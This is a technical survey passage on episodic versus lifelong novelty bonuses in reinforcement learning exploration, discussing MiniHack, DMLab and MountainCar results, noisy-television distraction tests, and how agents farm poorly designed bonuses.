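The lifelong bonus can also work when every episode has a new map, so the number of maps alone doesn't determine which bonus to use. In MiniHack's KeyRoom, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door to reach the exit, and the layout changes every episode. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages here instead of coordinates, the lifelong bonus scored 0.97 with unlimited maps and the episodic bonus scored 0.89. In MultiRoom with unlimited maps, counting messages raised the lifelong bonus's score from 0.00 to 0.99.

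Their explanation is that a message such as "The door opens!" is good news on every map, whereas a pair of coordinates may be next to the goal on one map and in a far corner on another. To make this precise, let $\psi(s)$ be the feature of state $s$ that the bonus counts, and let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward the agent can still obtain from $s$. The value of a feature $z$ on map $c$ is then

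$$V_c(z) = \min_{s \,:\, \psi(s) = z} V^*(s),$$

where $s$ ranges over the states that the agent can reach on that map. Taking the lowest value ensures that an agent which reaches a feature of high value really is in a good position.

A lifelong bonus sends the agent to one part of the feature space after another as each part loses its novelty. If $V_c$ is about the same on every map, the agent eventually reaches features that are valuable everywhere, and the task reward can then guide it. If $V_c$ changes a lot from map to map, the agent may have used up the bonus for a feature long before the episode in which that feature matters. An episodic bonus avoids this problem because it rewards the agent for covering as much of the feature space as it can in every episode. However, covering the space within each episode is harder, and may be impossible if episodes are short.

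Henaff and colleagues measured how much $V_c$ changes between episodes by computing the cosine similarity of the value functions for pairs of random episodes. The similarity is 1 if the two functions have the same shape. It averaged 0.198 for coordinates in MultiRoom, 0.951 for messages in MultiRoom and 0.991 for messages in KeyRoom. The lifelong bonus failed in the first case and succeeded in the other two.

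They also report that the similarity for coordinates falls from 1.000 with one map to 0.465 with three, 0.358 with five and 0.278 with ten, and that the lifelong bonus's score falls with it. This is weaker support than it looks, because the similarity falls only as the agent meets the same map less often. With $n$ maps, two random episodes have the same map with probability $1/n$, and their similarity is then exactly 1. If episodes on different maps have an average similarity of 0.198, the overall average is $0.198 + 0.802/n$, which matches all four numbers to three decimals. The similarity therefore adds no information beyond the number of maps.

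The comparison between messages and coordinates is better evidence, because in MultiRoom it changes the features but keeps the task the same. But the features differ in how many values they can take, as well as in how stable those values are. The study lists only a dozen messages for KeyRoom, whereas a MiniHack map is a grid of 79 by 21 cells. An agent can get through a dozen messages quickly, which may be part of why counting them helps.

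### Multiplying the two bonuses

A designer who uses a learned embedding may not know how much the value of its features changes between episodes. For this case, Henaff and colleagues propose multiplying the two bonuses:

$$b(s_t) = \mathbb{1}\big[N_e(\psi(s_t)) = 1\big] \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(\psi(s_t))}}.$$

The first factor is 1 on the first visit in the episode and 0 otherwise. In the corridor example, it is 1 at every step of every corridor, so only the lifelong factor differs between corridors, and the agent tries them one after another.

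In MultiRoom, the agent starts in different places, so over time it visits all coordinates about equally often and the lifelong factor shrinks at about the same rate everywhere. The product is then the episodic bonus times a small constant, which has little effect because the researchers divide the bonus by its running standard deviation. This may also explain why the lifelong bonus fails by itself in this task. If the bonus is roughly the same everywhere, an agent gets as much reward for pacing up and down as for going on to the next room. The first-visit factor removes the reward for pacing.

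| Task | Number of maps | Feature counted | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | unlimited | coordinates | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | 1 | coordinates | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom | unlimited | messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom | unlimited | messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

Adding the episodic and lifelong bonuses works less well than multiplying them, because the lifelong bonus keeps shrinking during training. Suppose the agent has been down one corridor 400 times and another 100 times, and the lifelong bonus per step is 0.05 in the first and 0.10 in the second. The episodic bonus is 1 in both. The sums are 1.05 and 1.10, a difference of about 5%, which may barely affect the agent's behavior. The products are 0.05 and 0.10, so the bonus is twice as large in the less familiar corridor. Giving the lifelong bonus a larger weight in the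 sum would help for a while, but no fixed weight suits both the beginning and the end of training.

The researchers then replaced the counts with bonuses that need no hand-picked features. They combined E3B's episodic bonus with the lifelong parts of RND, NovelD and AGAC, by adding and by multiplying, and trained agents on the 16 MiniHack tasks from the original E3B paper. None of the sums was meaningfully better than E3B alone, even with the weight tuned over values from 1 to 100,000. Multiplying by RND or NovelD improved the median score and the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) by a large and statistically significant amount.

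They also tried multiplying NovelD by Never Give Up's nearest-neighbour bonus instead of E3B's, which did considerably worse. They suggest this is because an embedding dimension with a large scale can dominate ordinary distance, while E3B's ellipse adjusts the scale of each dimension.

Two tests on images gave the expected results. E3B again beat RND and ICM in Habitat, where the buildings change, while RND did well and E3B poorly in Montezuma's Revenge, where the rooms stay the same. The product of the two bonuses nearly matched RND in Montezuma's Revenge, and in Habitat it beat the lifelong bonuses but not E3B alone. The product is therefore a reasonable choice when a designer doesn't know which bonus suits the task, but a designer who knows that one is unsuited should leave it out. Each method had only three training runs, so these experiments are better evidence of which methods did better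 than of how much better they did.

The lifelong factor in this product can shrink the bonus for a familiar place towards zero, whereas Never Give Up's RND multiplier never falls below 1. The shrinking bonus could explain the result in Habitat, if rooms in a new building look enough like rooms from earlier ones for the RND error to be small.

### The policy has to remember too

An episodic bonus can lead the agent to useful information, but the agent benefits only if its policy still remembers that information later in the episode. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They trained policies with six kinds of network under three conditions: E3B, NovelD and no bonus. GRU and LSTM are older recurrent networks, RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer sequence models,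 and the sixth network has no memory. "Memory" here means the network's internal state, not the episodic memory used to compute the bonus.

In the MysteryPath task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same throughout the episode, so the agent can find the way by trial and error if it remembers where it went wrong. In the standard version, the agent receives a reward only for reaching the goal. In another version, it also receives 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. The table gives success rates averaged over ten training runs.

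| Policy network | Goal reward only | Goal reward, E3B | Progress reward | Progress reward, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Without a bonus, the five networks with memory perform almost the same. With E3B, RetNet succeeds more than three times as often as it does without a bonus, while GRU hardly improves. Testing E3B only with a GRU policy would have suggested that it was nearly useless for this task. When Malegaonkar and colleagues raised the bonus weight tenfold, RetNet's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.48, but GRU's fell from 0.18 to 0.13.

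When the task already rewarded progress, E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with memory and left GatedDeltaNet's about the same. The researchers attribute this to E3B giving a bonus at every step, which interferes with an already informative reward. NovelD, which gives a bonus only on first visits, did less damage. It lowered GRU's success rate from 0.31 to 0.26 and raised GatedDeltaNet's from 0.67 to 0.82.

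However, an agent can still need a bonus when task rewards are frequent. In a third version, the agent received small rewards for re-entering familiar tiles. Without a bonus, success rates fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. E3B raised them to 0.55 for RetNet and 0.62 for GatedDeltaNet.

A bonus also helped when mistakes were penalized. Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 for every step off the path. A perfect agent never incurs this penalty, but without a bonus every network's success rate fell to zero because the agents learned to stay on tiles they knew to be safe. Either bonus brought the success rates of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to between 0.55 and 0.59. NovelD's bonus was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so a bonus does not have to exceed the penalty at each step to work.

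The benefit of a good memory depends on how much the agent has to remember. In a MiniGrid task, the agent has to look at an object near the start and later choose the matching side of a fork. It sees only 3 by 3 cells, so it has to search for the object, but it then needs to remember only which of two objects it saw. Without a bonus, agents using GRU, LSTM and RetNet chose the right side about half the time, no better than guessing. E3B raised their success rates to 0.92, 0.98 and 0.91, respectively. In a third task, the environment shows a sequence of ten symbols that the agent then has to repeat in reverse. The agent can't affect which symbols it sees, and neither bonus changed any success rate by more than 0.08.

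This study does not settle how far back to judge novelty, because neither E3B nor NovelD is purely lifelong. It also covers only three small tasks, all with discrete actions, and uses a single training algorithm.

### A rule for choosing

A lifelong bonus suits tasks where the same places or events are worth reaching in every episode. An episodic bonus suits tasks where they change from one episode to the next, as long as each episode gives the agent time to search much of its surroundings. When it is unclear which case applies, the normalized product of the two bonuses is a good choice. Before adding an episodic bonus, it is worth checking whether the task reward already rewards the progress that matters. Before judging one a failure, it is worth checking that the policy can remember what the bonus leads it to find.

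The detailed evidence for this rule comes from small gridworlds, and the clearest comparisons use features that the researchers chose by hand. The results in Habitat and Montezuma's Revenge also support the rule, but they cover only one example of each kind of task. Few real tasks belong so clearly to one kind. A household robot, for instance, may find the kettle in a different place every morning while the kitchen stays put.

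### The same choice in training language models

When reinforcement learning trains a language model to solve mathematics problems, the model writes several answers to each question and is rewarded for the correct ones, but over time it tends to produce fewer different answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared two remedies that differ in how much of the model's history they use. The first, a lifelong bonus, adds $1/\sqrt{N}$, minus a constant, where $N$ is how often the model has given that answer to that question during training. The second, a batch penalty, penalizes an answer for matching others in the current batch of eight. As with their counterparts in a maze, a model with the lifelong bonus could fill a batch with eight copies of one rare answer, and a model with the batch penalty could give the same eight answers every time it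 sees the question. Both remedies generally improved on training without a bonus. Models with the lifelong bonus solved more of the training questions. At the end of training, models with the batch penalty had a slightly higher share of test questions with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points across all four combinations of model and training set.

A batch is only a loose equivalent of an episode, since the model answers each question in one go. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer one. Its language-model agent carries out household tasks in a text-based world and loses 1/40 of the reward for success whenever it receives an observation it has already had in that episode. In an episode of fixed length, this is equivalent to rewarding each new observation, as the first-visit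 bonus does. After a short training run with the penalty, 37% of observations in unfamiliar scenes were repeats, compared with 62% after the same training without it. The agent found the object it needed in 86% of episodes instead of 65%. Each figure comes from a single training run. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) describes the lifelong alternative for agents that use web applications. A record of what the agent has tried carries over between episodes, so rewards for novelty become rarer as a session goes on.

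## Testing whether a bonus resists distraction

A reachability bonus depends on how well a network estimates steps, while a bonus such as Never Give Up's or E3B's depends on what its embedding leaves out. A designer therefore has to test whether the trained agent explores or distracts itself. The task score alone is a poor guide. In one kind of DMLab maze, which Savinov and colleagues call "Sparse", plain PPO earned 27.0 per episode and the offline version of Episodic Curiosity earned 26.2. The start and goal in these mazes are sometimes in the same room, so an agent can score well without going far. Without the task reward, Episodic Curiosity covered two and a half times as much ground as PPO in the same mazes.

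### A test procedure

1. Train the agent on the bonus alone, without task reward, and measure coverage throughout training.
2. Train two more agents under the same conditions, one without a bonus and one with a bonus for its true position.
3. Add a distraction that the agent can trigger, and train all three agents again. Then do the same with a distraction that changes by itself.
4. Put the task reward back and repeat the comparison.
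5. Watch the agents and record how often they trigger the distraction. If they overuse some action, remove it and see whether coverage recovers.

Savinov and colleagues did most of this, though not all of it together. Their Grid Oracle agent receives a bonus based on its true position. The maze is divided into square cells, and the agent earns a reward for each new cell it enters in an episode. Firing a weapon or changing a channel leaves the agent in the same cell, so neither earns a bonus. The Grid Oracle uses coordinates that the other agents don't have, so it serves only as a reference point. Its bonus can still distract it from its task. In a level where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, the Grid Oracle scored 8.97 against 9.41 for plain PPO, because it sometimes ran around too much and missed objects.

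The coverage measure should leave out anything the distraction can change, because otherwise a distracted agent can score higher. The grid world in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) contains a noisy television and has 371 states, because the noise counts as part of the state. An RND agent covered 91% of them, while an agent trained to reach a given goal covered only 36%. But the RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the room with the television, which also reduced its success rate slightly more, by about 11% compared with 8%.

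What to count depends on the task. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) counted torso positions for a simulated ant and cube positions for a robot arm moving a cube from one bin to another. Their simulated humanoid learned to escape a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall. A count of positions can't distinguish jumping over the wall from walking around the maze, which is one reason to watch the agent as well.

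If the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, the test also needs a control that rewards only survival. Savinov and colleagues trained a MuJoCo ant with a constant bonus of 1 at every step. It stayed alive longer than an ant without a bonus but hardly moved, and its coverage was 1.7 compared with 1.4. Episodic Curiosity reached 5.0, so its gain did not come from survival alone.

### Coverage and firing in DMLab

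The table gives the DMLab results after 20 million steps, averaged over 30 training runs. Coverage is the reward that the Grid Oracle would have given each agent.

| Agent | Coverage, no task reward | Coverage, no fire button | Task reward, distant goals | Task reward, mazes with doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 191 | 217 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| ICM | 72 | 87 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Episodic Curiosity, offline | 475 | 492 | 24.7 | 8.5 |
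| Episodic Curiosity, online | 472 | 457 | 40.5 | 19.8 |
| Grid Oracle | 796 | 795 | 54.3 | 29.4 |

Without task reward, plain PPO has nothing to learn from, so 191 is roughly what an agent covers by moving at random. An uninformative bonus should leave coverage near that level. ICM's 72 is far below it, so the bonus trained the agent to stay where it was. ICM's coverage rose early in training and then fell, so a single early measurement could have made it look like a success. Savinov and colleagues worry that in a real task the peak might pass before the agent finds its first reward.

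In their videos, the ICM agent habitually fires until it runs out of ammunition, and this habit is even stronger without task reward. The Episodic Curiosity agent, which had the same nine actions, did not develop the habit.

Even without the fire button, ICM covered only 87 against PPO's 217, so firing was not the whole problem. The agent now collected the bonus by staying close to textured walls. A coding error probably doesn't explain this, since the same implementation of ICM learned to reach the goal every time in VizDoom. But the VizDoom agent could only move forward and turn, and a test with so few actions may miss a weakness that appears once the agent can do things whose results are harder to predict.

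The coverage test also reveals failures of Episodic Curiosity itself. Coverage fell to 43 when the researchers used a reachability network trained on a different level, a single room whose wall textures never changed. It fell to 48 when they replaced only the network's comparator with a simple dot product. Both agents did worse than random movement, even without a television to distract them.

Coverage can't replace the task score, though. The offline and online versions of Episodic Curiosity cover almost the same area, but with distant goals the online version scores 40.5 and the offline version 24.7.

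### A television in the corner of the view

Savinov and colleagues tested the thought experiment directly by covering the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a screen. In three versions, an extra action switched the screen to a random animal picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30. In the passive version, the screen showed new static at every step, whatever the agent did. In the last version, the static changed only when the agent used the extra action. The table gives the task reward in the mazes with distant goals, again averaged over 30 runs.

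| Screen | PPO | ICM | Episodic Curiosity, offline | Episodic Curiosity, online | Grid Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 54.3 |
| 3 pictures | 6.5 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 20.5 | 35.4 |
| 10 pictures | 8.3 | 4.7 | 10.2 | 17.8 | 35.9 |
| 30 pictures | 6.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 16.8 | 36.3 |
| Passive static | 8.7 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 26.0 | 35.5 |
| Action-triggered static | 6.1 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 35.4 |

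With any of the screens, ICM does worse than PPO, and both versions of Episodic Curiosity do better. Savinov and colleagues conclude that their method is reasonably robust to all these sources of randomness. That conclusion is generous for the offline agent with 30 pictures, which earns 1.1 more than PPO, compared with 16.1 more without a screen.

Distraction does not explain the whole fall from 24.7 to 7.4, however. The Grid Oracle also loses about a third of its reward, although no picture can earn it a bonus. The screen makes the task itself harder by covering a quarter of the view with pixels that the policy has to learn to ignore. The extra action seems to contribute little to this loss, since the Grid Oracle scores 35.5 when the static changes by itself and 35.4 when an action changes it.

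### Separating distraction from a harder task

A rough way to separate the two is to assume that the screen alone would reduce every agent's reward by the same proportion as it reduces the Grid Oracle's. The next table gives the share of its original reward that each agent kept.

| Screen | Episodic Curiosity, offline | Episodic Curiosity, online | Grid Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pictures | 56% | 51% | 65% |
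| 10 pictures | 41% | 44% | 66% |
| 30 pictures | 30% | 41% | 67% |
| Passive static | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| Action-triggered static | 46% | 31% | 65% |

With passive static, the online agent keeps almost exactly the same share of its original score as the Grid Oracle, so there is no sign that the static made its bonus less effective. With action-triggered static, the online agent would have earned 26.4 if it had kept 65% of its original 40.5, but it earned 12.5. By this estimate, about half of the 28 points it lost are due to the harder task and the other half to something about the bonus.

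Comparing the two kinds of static gives the best evidence in the experiment, because it needs no assumption about proportions. Both screens hide the same part of the view and show the same kind of random pixels. If anything, static that changes only when the agent acts should be easier to ignore. The Grid Oracle scores the same with either kind, but the online agent's reward falls from 26.0 to 12.5 when the static is action-triggered. In the easier "Sparse" mazes, the online agent's reward also falls, from 28.2 to 18.9, while the Grid Oracle's goes from 38.8 to 39.3. The offline agent also does worse with action-triggered static in both kinds of maze, but by a smaller margin.

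One would expect this if the reachability network had learned to treat a changed picture as a sign of distance, a cue that only action-triggered static provides. The agent would then receive a bonus for pressing.

A larger set of pictures clearly hurts the offline agent, but its effect on the online agent is less certain. The Grid Oracle's score hardly changes between 3 and 30 pictures, so a harder task can't explain why the offline agent's score falls by almost half, from 13.8 to 7.4. The online agent's score falls less, from 20.5 to 16.8, and in the "Sparse" mazes its scores of 24.3, 26.6 and 18.5 show no steady trend.

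### What the television scores can't settle

The assumption of equal proportions is weak. In the "Sparse" mazes, plain PPO's reward fell from 27.0 without a screen to between 8.5 and 11.6 with one, so it kept at most 43%, while the Grid Oracle kept at least 65%. PPO has no novelty bonus to draw it to the screen, so a screen can evidently reduce some agents' reward by far more than a third just by making the task harder. The offline version of Episodic Curiosity might be one of these agents. Comparing two screens of the same size is therefore safer than comparing a screen with no screen.

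For the television experiments, Savinov and colleagues also reported only task rewards, not coverage or how often each agent pressed the button, although they say their videos show the agent still exploring reasonably well. A low score could mean that the agent spends its time pressing the button, or that it rarely presses the button but gets an unreliable bonus in the rest of the maze because the screen causes errors in the reachability network. Removing the button would fix the first problem but might do little for the second.

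Two further controls would help to tell these explanations apart. The designer could blank out the screen in the images that go to the reachability network but leave it in those that go to the policy. The task would be as hard as before, so any improvement would have to come from the change to the bonus. The designer could also make the screen change at the times when another agent pressed its button in an earlier run. The screen would then change just as often, but the agent could not cause the changes. If the score stayed low, the likelier explanation would be that the changes make the network less accurate. Counting button presses would take less work than either control and should be part of any such test.

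### MiniGrid with noise

Jiang and colleagues tested whether ETD, their temporal-distance bonus, resists noise in MiniGrid. They added Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1 to every observation, so that no two were identical, and compared ETD with NovelD, E3B and DEIR over five training runs.

NovelD failed completely, even on a level with one key and one door that it learns well without noise. The noise makes every observation unique, so NovelD's first-visit rule excludes nothing. E3B and DEIR performed reasonably well, and ETD performed best. Jiang and colleagues conclude that temporal distance is a more accurate measure of similarity between noisy states than the embeddings E3B and DEIR use.

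NovelD has the same trouble even in environments without added noise. MiniHack's observations include a time-step counter, and Henaff and colleagues found that this counter caused the standard version of NovelD to fail.

These results matter to anyone considering exact counts. But the agent controls neither the Gaussian noise nor the time counter, so the MiniGrid experiment tests whether a bonus can still recognize a familiar place through noise, not whether an agent will stop exploring to produce noise. Control can matter a lot, since in DMLab the online version of Episodic Curiosity passed the test with noise the agent didn't control but lost half its reward when the agent could produce the noise itself.

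Mohamed and colleagues' claim of noise resistance has a similar limit. Their method, C-TeC, has no episodic memory and gives a bonus for actions whose later consequences are hard for a contrastive network to predict. They report that a noisy television doesn't change its performance, and explain that static redrawn at every step doesn't help the network match a state with its future. A picture that stays on the screen until the agent changes it would help, as it would help ETD's network. Mohamed and colleagues compared C-TeC with ETD only without a television. When trained on the bonus alone, the two covered about as much of an ant maze as each other. ETD did better with the robot arm, while C-TeC did better with the humanoid and much better in Crafter.

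### Later tests with action-triggered noise

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) repeats the warning that inverse-dynamics embeddings may fail when noise depends on the agent's actions, but few tests of episodic bonuses have used such noise.

*RIDE* (2020), which introduced the RIDE bonus, includes an early distraction test. In a MiniGrid level with several rooms, a ball changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action. The ICM agent was drawn to the ball, and its performance dropped. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* cites the RIDE paper as evidence that an agent can reliably avoid noisy televisions in MiniGrid. However, the ball has only a few possible colours, which suits RIDE's exact count. This makes the test more like the DMLab screen with three pictures than the one with static.

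Hou and colleagues ran the most direct test of a temporal-distance bonus. They compared ETD, which they abbreviate as EDT, with their Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which rewards improvement in a predictor. They first tested the bonuses without an agent, using images of handwritten digits. The image of a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and the image of a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus went to zero for both after about 150 steps, while ETD's bonus stayed higher for the random digits. This test takes little compute and can be run before training any policy, but it can't show whether an agent would act on the difference.

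They then trained agents without task reward in a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 positions to visit. One version had no noise, and another had a wall of static in the middle room. In a third, a random photograph replaced the agent's entire view whenever it chose to do nothing. This is a harsher distraction than the television in DMLab, because there are far too many photographs to exhaust in an episode and the agent can't see any of the maze around them.

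ETD had the highest coverage without noise, at 1,276 positions over ten runs. LPM had the highest coverage with the wall of static (1,434) and with the photographs (1,340). Hou and colleagues report that all the other methods lost significant coverage to noise, especially when the agent triggered it. They suggest that bonuses based on similarity need a lot of data to distinguish the photographs from the maze.

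The reported averages are a reason for some caution about the size of the effect. LPM covered 1,348 positions on average over the three versions, which implies about 1,269 without noise. It therefore covered 165 more positions with the wall of static than without it. A difference of that size between two versions may have nothing to do with distraction. LPM also led the second-best result by 95 positions on average, so in at least one noisy version another method still covered about 1,240 positions or more.

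Hou and colleagues give exact figures for a second environment, MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They gave the agent an extra control that, when set above zero, freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. They measured coverage as the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that the agent visited during training, averaged over five runs.

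| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 77% | 67% | 12% |
| ETD | 82% | 54% | 35% |
| RND | 46% | 28% | 39% |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics embeddings | 91% | 13% | 86% |

ETD loses about a third of its coverage, far less than the surprise bonus with an inverse-dynamics embedding and far more than LPM. But some of this loss is unrelated to the bonus. An untrained policy will probably set the extra control above zero about half the time, which keeps the car still for about half of all steps and slows down every agent. The comparison includes neither an agent without a bonus nor one with a bonus for true position, so the size of this handicap is unknown. Coverage is also totaled over all of training, whereas ETD rewards the agent for covering ground within each episode. An agent that repeated the same long route in every episode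 would earn a large bonus from ETD but have low total coverage.

The evidence for Never Give Up and E3B is even less direct. Hou and colleagues ran their own implementation of Never Give Up only on the ordinary version of Montezuma's Revenge, where it found no reward in 50 million steps, a small fraction of the training in the original work. E3B's results with noise come from the passive tests in MiniGrid and MiniHack. The closest measurement is the fall from 91% to 13% in MountainCar, because Never Give Up and E3B use the same kind of embedding, although they compare it with a memory instead of a prediction.

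## How agents farm the bonus through the representation

An episodic bonus depends on an observation only through its embedding or the features the designer chose to count. If the embedding keeps too much detail, the agent can farm the bonus by collecting it repeatedly without exploring. An embedding that drops too much detail makes new places look like old ones, so the agent is no longer rewarded for exploring.

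### Detail that changes by itself

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a game, Random Disco Maze, to test how much the embedding matters when the view is full of irrelevant changes. Each episode uses a new maze on a 21 by 21 grid. The agent sees the whole maze, moves one square at a time, and receives no task reward. The episode ends if it walks into a wall. At every step, the game randomly recolours each piece of wall from a set of five colours. A maze with 200 pieces of wall would have $5^{200}$, or about $10^{140}$, possible colourings, so the agent practically never sees the same image twice.

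With the learned embedding, Never Give Up's agent explored any maze the game generated. Much like a depth-first search, it followed a branch as far as it could, then went back, often a few dozen steps, to an unexplored area. An agent that used a random, untrained network as the embedding did not learn to explore, and neither did an RND agent. Both learned to avoid the walls, but they could produce new states at every step by moving back and forth between two squares.

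This happens because an untrained network can place two colourings of the same maze about as far apart as two images from different positions. The ten nearest neighbours then all lie near the typical distance. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the pseudo-count formula gives a bonus close to 9.9 per step wherever the agent goes, so the total changes only if the agent dies early.

A high, steady bonus combined with low coverage is a sign that the agent is farming the bonus. A designer can check for this problem before training a policy by recording several observations from one position and several from different positions, then comparing their embeddings. If embeddings from the same position are as far apart as embeddings from different positions, the agent will get as large a bonus for standing still as for exploring.

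Training on inverse dynamics worked in this game because the wall colours carry no information about the agent's action, but that can change as the policy learns. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) proves that a related kind of inverse model can discard everything the agent doesn't affect. But the proof assumes that the agent's choice of action doesn't depend on the irrelevant detail. If a policy learns to turn left whenever the wall ahead is red, the colour helps to predict the action, so training favours keeping it in the embedding. Random actions avoid this but may take a very long time to reach every part of a difficult environment.

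### A clock in the observation

A bonus that counts exact states fails if even one number in the state keeps changing. Henaff and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose camera picks up a clock, a television and trees moving outside the window.

MiniHack has such a clock. Its observations consist of a symbolic map, a text message about the latest event, and a list of statistics that includes the agent's position, its health and the number of steps taken. The original NovelD counts visits using the whole observation, so the step counter makes every state count as a first visit. This reduces the bonus to its RND part, $\max\{b_{\text{RND}}(s_{t+1}) - c\, b_{\text{RND}}(s_t), 0\}$, which an agent can farm.

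For instance, suppose $c = 0.5$ and the RND error is 1 in a corridor and 3 in the room beside it. Stepping into the room earns $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. Stepping out earns nothing, because $1 - 1.5$ is negative. An agent that keeps stepping in and out earns 2.5 every two steps until the RND network has learned what the room looks like. Without the clock, it would earn 2.5 only once per episode.

Counting only positions or only messages leaves the clock out of the bonus, but the two counts suit different tasks. Position counts suit navigation tasks, but they give no bonus for using an object on the spot. Skill tasks are better served by message counts, which give no bonus for crossing a room where no message appears. Counting only the symbolic map also did better than the original over all 16 tasks.

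It is hard to predict which feature will suit a task. Messages were the wrong choice for NovelD in MultiRoom, but a lifelong count of messages worked well in another version of the same task.

Logging the share of steps that the bonus treats as first visits can reveal a clock. If the share stays near 100% through a long episode, even while the agent stands still, some part of the observation is probably acting as a clock. The simplest remedy is to remove that part from the bonus's input but keep it in the policy's, since the policy may need the time remaining. E3B's success in MiniHack suggests that a learned embedding can do the same without anyone finding the clock first.

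Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that the timer in Pitfall! hurts their agent. If it does, it would act through RND rather than the episodic part of the bonus. RND uses raw images, in which the timer can make many views of one room count as different states, whereas the inverse dynamics embedding probably captures little about the timer. The researchers also conjecture that RND does poorly in this game because its agents tend to linger near danger, which is present in every room, and because many rooms look alike.

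### Distractions that the agent controls

A television with a remote control is harder to keep out of the embedding, because the picture can reveal that the agent pressed the button. If all the agent's other actions visibly move it, a model can recognize a button press from the lack of movement and doesn't need to encode the picture. If the agent can also stand still or push against a wall, only the screen distinguishes those actions from a press.

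Even then, a rough code for the picture is nearly enough to detect a press. Suppose the embedding sorts pictures at random into $m$ groups. It misses a press when the new picture falls into the same group as the old one, which happens once in $m$ presses on average. With 2 groups it misses half of all presses, with 16 about 6%, and with 32 about 3%. More groups help little, so training might reduce an endless supply of static to a few dozen groups, and their novelty would run out within an episode.

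But 32 continuous numbers could also encode the static finely enough that the agent would never run out of new patterns. Never Give Up and E3B are therefore at risk from a television that the agent operates, but we can't tell from the training objective alone how badly it would affect them.

The DMLab and MountainCar results support this argument indirectly, because firing and action-triggered noise distracted agents whose prediction-error bonuses use the same kind of embedding. The television experiments of Savinov and colleagues fit the argument less well. If the embedding filtered out passive static but not static that the agent triggers, ICM should do better with passive static. In the "Sparse" mazes, it scored 7.7 with passive static and 7.6 with action-triggered static. Both scores were worse than those of plain PPO, which has no bonus and scored 11.6 and 9.8. Firing and textured walls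 may already have distracted the ICM agent so much that the kind of static made little difference, but the comparison can't confirm that the embedding filters out only passive static.

A more accurate embedding of the controllable state would not remove the risk. Lamb and colleagues call something irrelevant only if it can never interact with the agent. By that definition, a television that the agent can operate by remote control is part of the controllable state, so a perfect embedding would include it. Their inverse models ignored the television in a robot-arm experiment, but that television played a looped video regardless of what the arm did.

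A designer can test whether an embedding encodes the current channel by training a small classifier to predict the channel from it. If the classifier succeeds, the designer can then check whether the vectors for different channels are as far apart as those for different places. The most reliable remedy is to remove the action that changes the channel, or to mask the screen in the images used to compute the bonus.

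### New views of the same place

An agent that turns around in a street sees a different image without having gone anywhere. Inverse dynamics can't filter out this change, because the agent caused it by turning. A new angle on a familiar corner can therefore count as a new state.

Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, tried to solve this problem with language. People describe a fire hydrant in a park in much the same words from any side, so a bonus based on descriptions should not reward the agent for walking around it. The researchers kept Never Give Up's memory and pseudo-count but dropped the RND factor and the family of policies, and then changed the embedding:

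- In one version, a captioning program with access to the simulator's internal state described each scene, and a pretrained language model turned the caption into a vector.
- In another version, no captions were necessary. The embedding came from the image half of a model, such as CLIP, that had learned to match photographs with their captions.

Only the bonus used these embeddings. The policy still learned from images.

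The table gives average coverage over five training runs without task reward in City, a simulated urban area of 270 by 270 metres. Every episode has a new map and lasts 11,250 steps, during which day turns into night, so the same street changes in appearance. Coverage is the number of squares the agent visits on a 32 by 32 grid, which includes some squares it can't reach.

| What the bonus compares | Squares visited |
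|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |
| Controllable states, as in Never Give Up | 83 |
| Images, embedded by a network trained to classify objects | 111 |
| Images, embedded by networks trained with captions | 153 to 162 |
| Captions, embedded as text | 225 to 241 |
| True position, as coordinates | 346 |
| True position, as one of the grid squares | 539 |

With controllable states, the agent covered only about 40% more ground than one that moved at random. Image embeddings from caption-trained models roughly doubled its coverage, and the captions themselves nearly tripled it.

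The last two rows show that the form of the representation matters as well as its content. Both versions record exactly where the agent is. With coordinates, a state a few metres away is always similar to the last few states in memory, whereas with grid squares, every unvisited square is equally new. The grid version also has an advantage because the coverage score is measured in the same squares.

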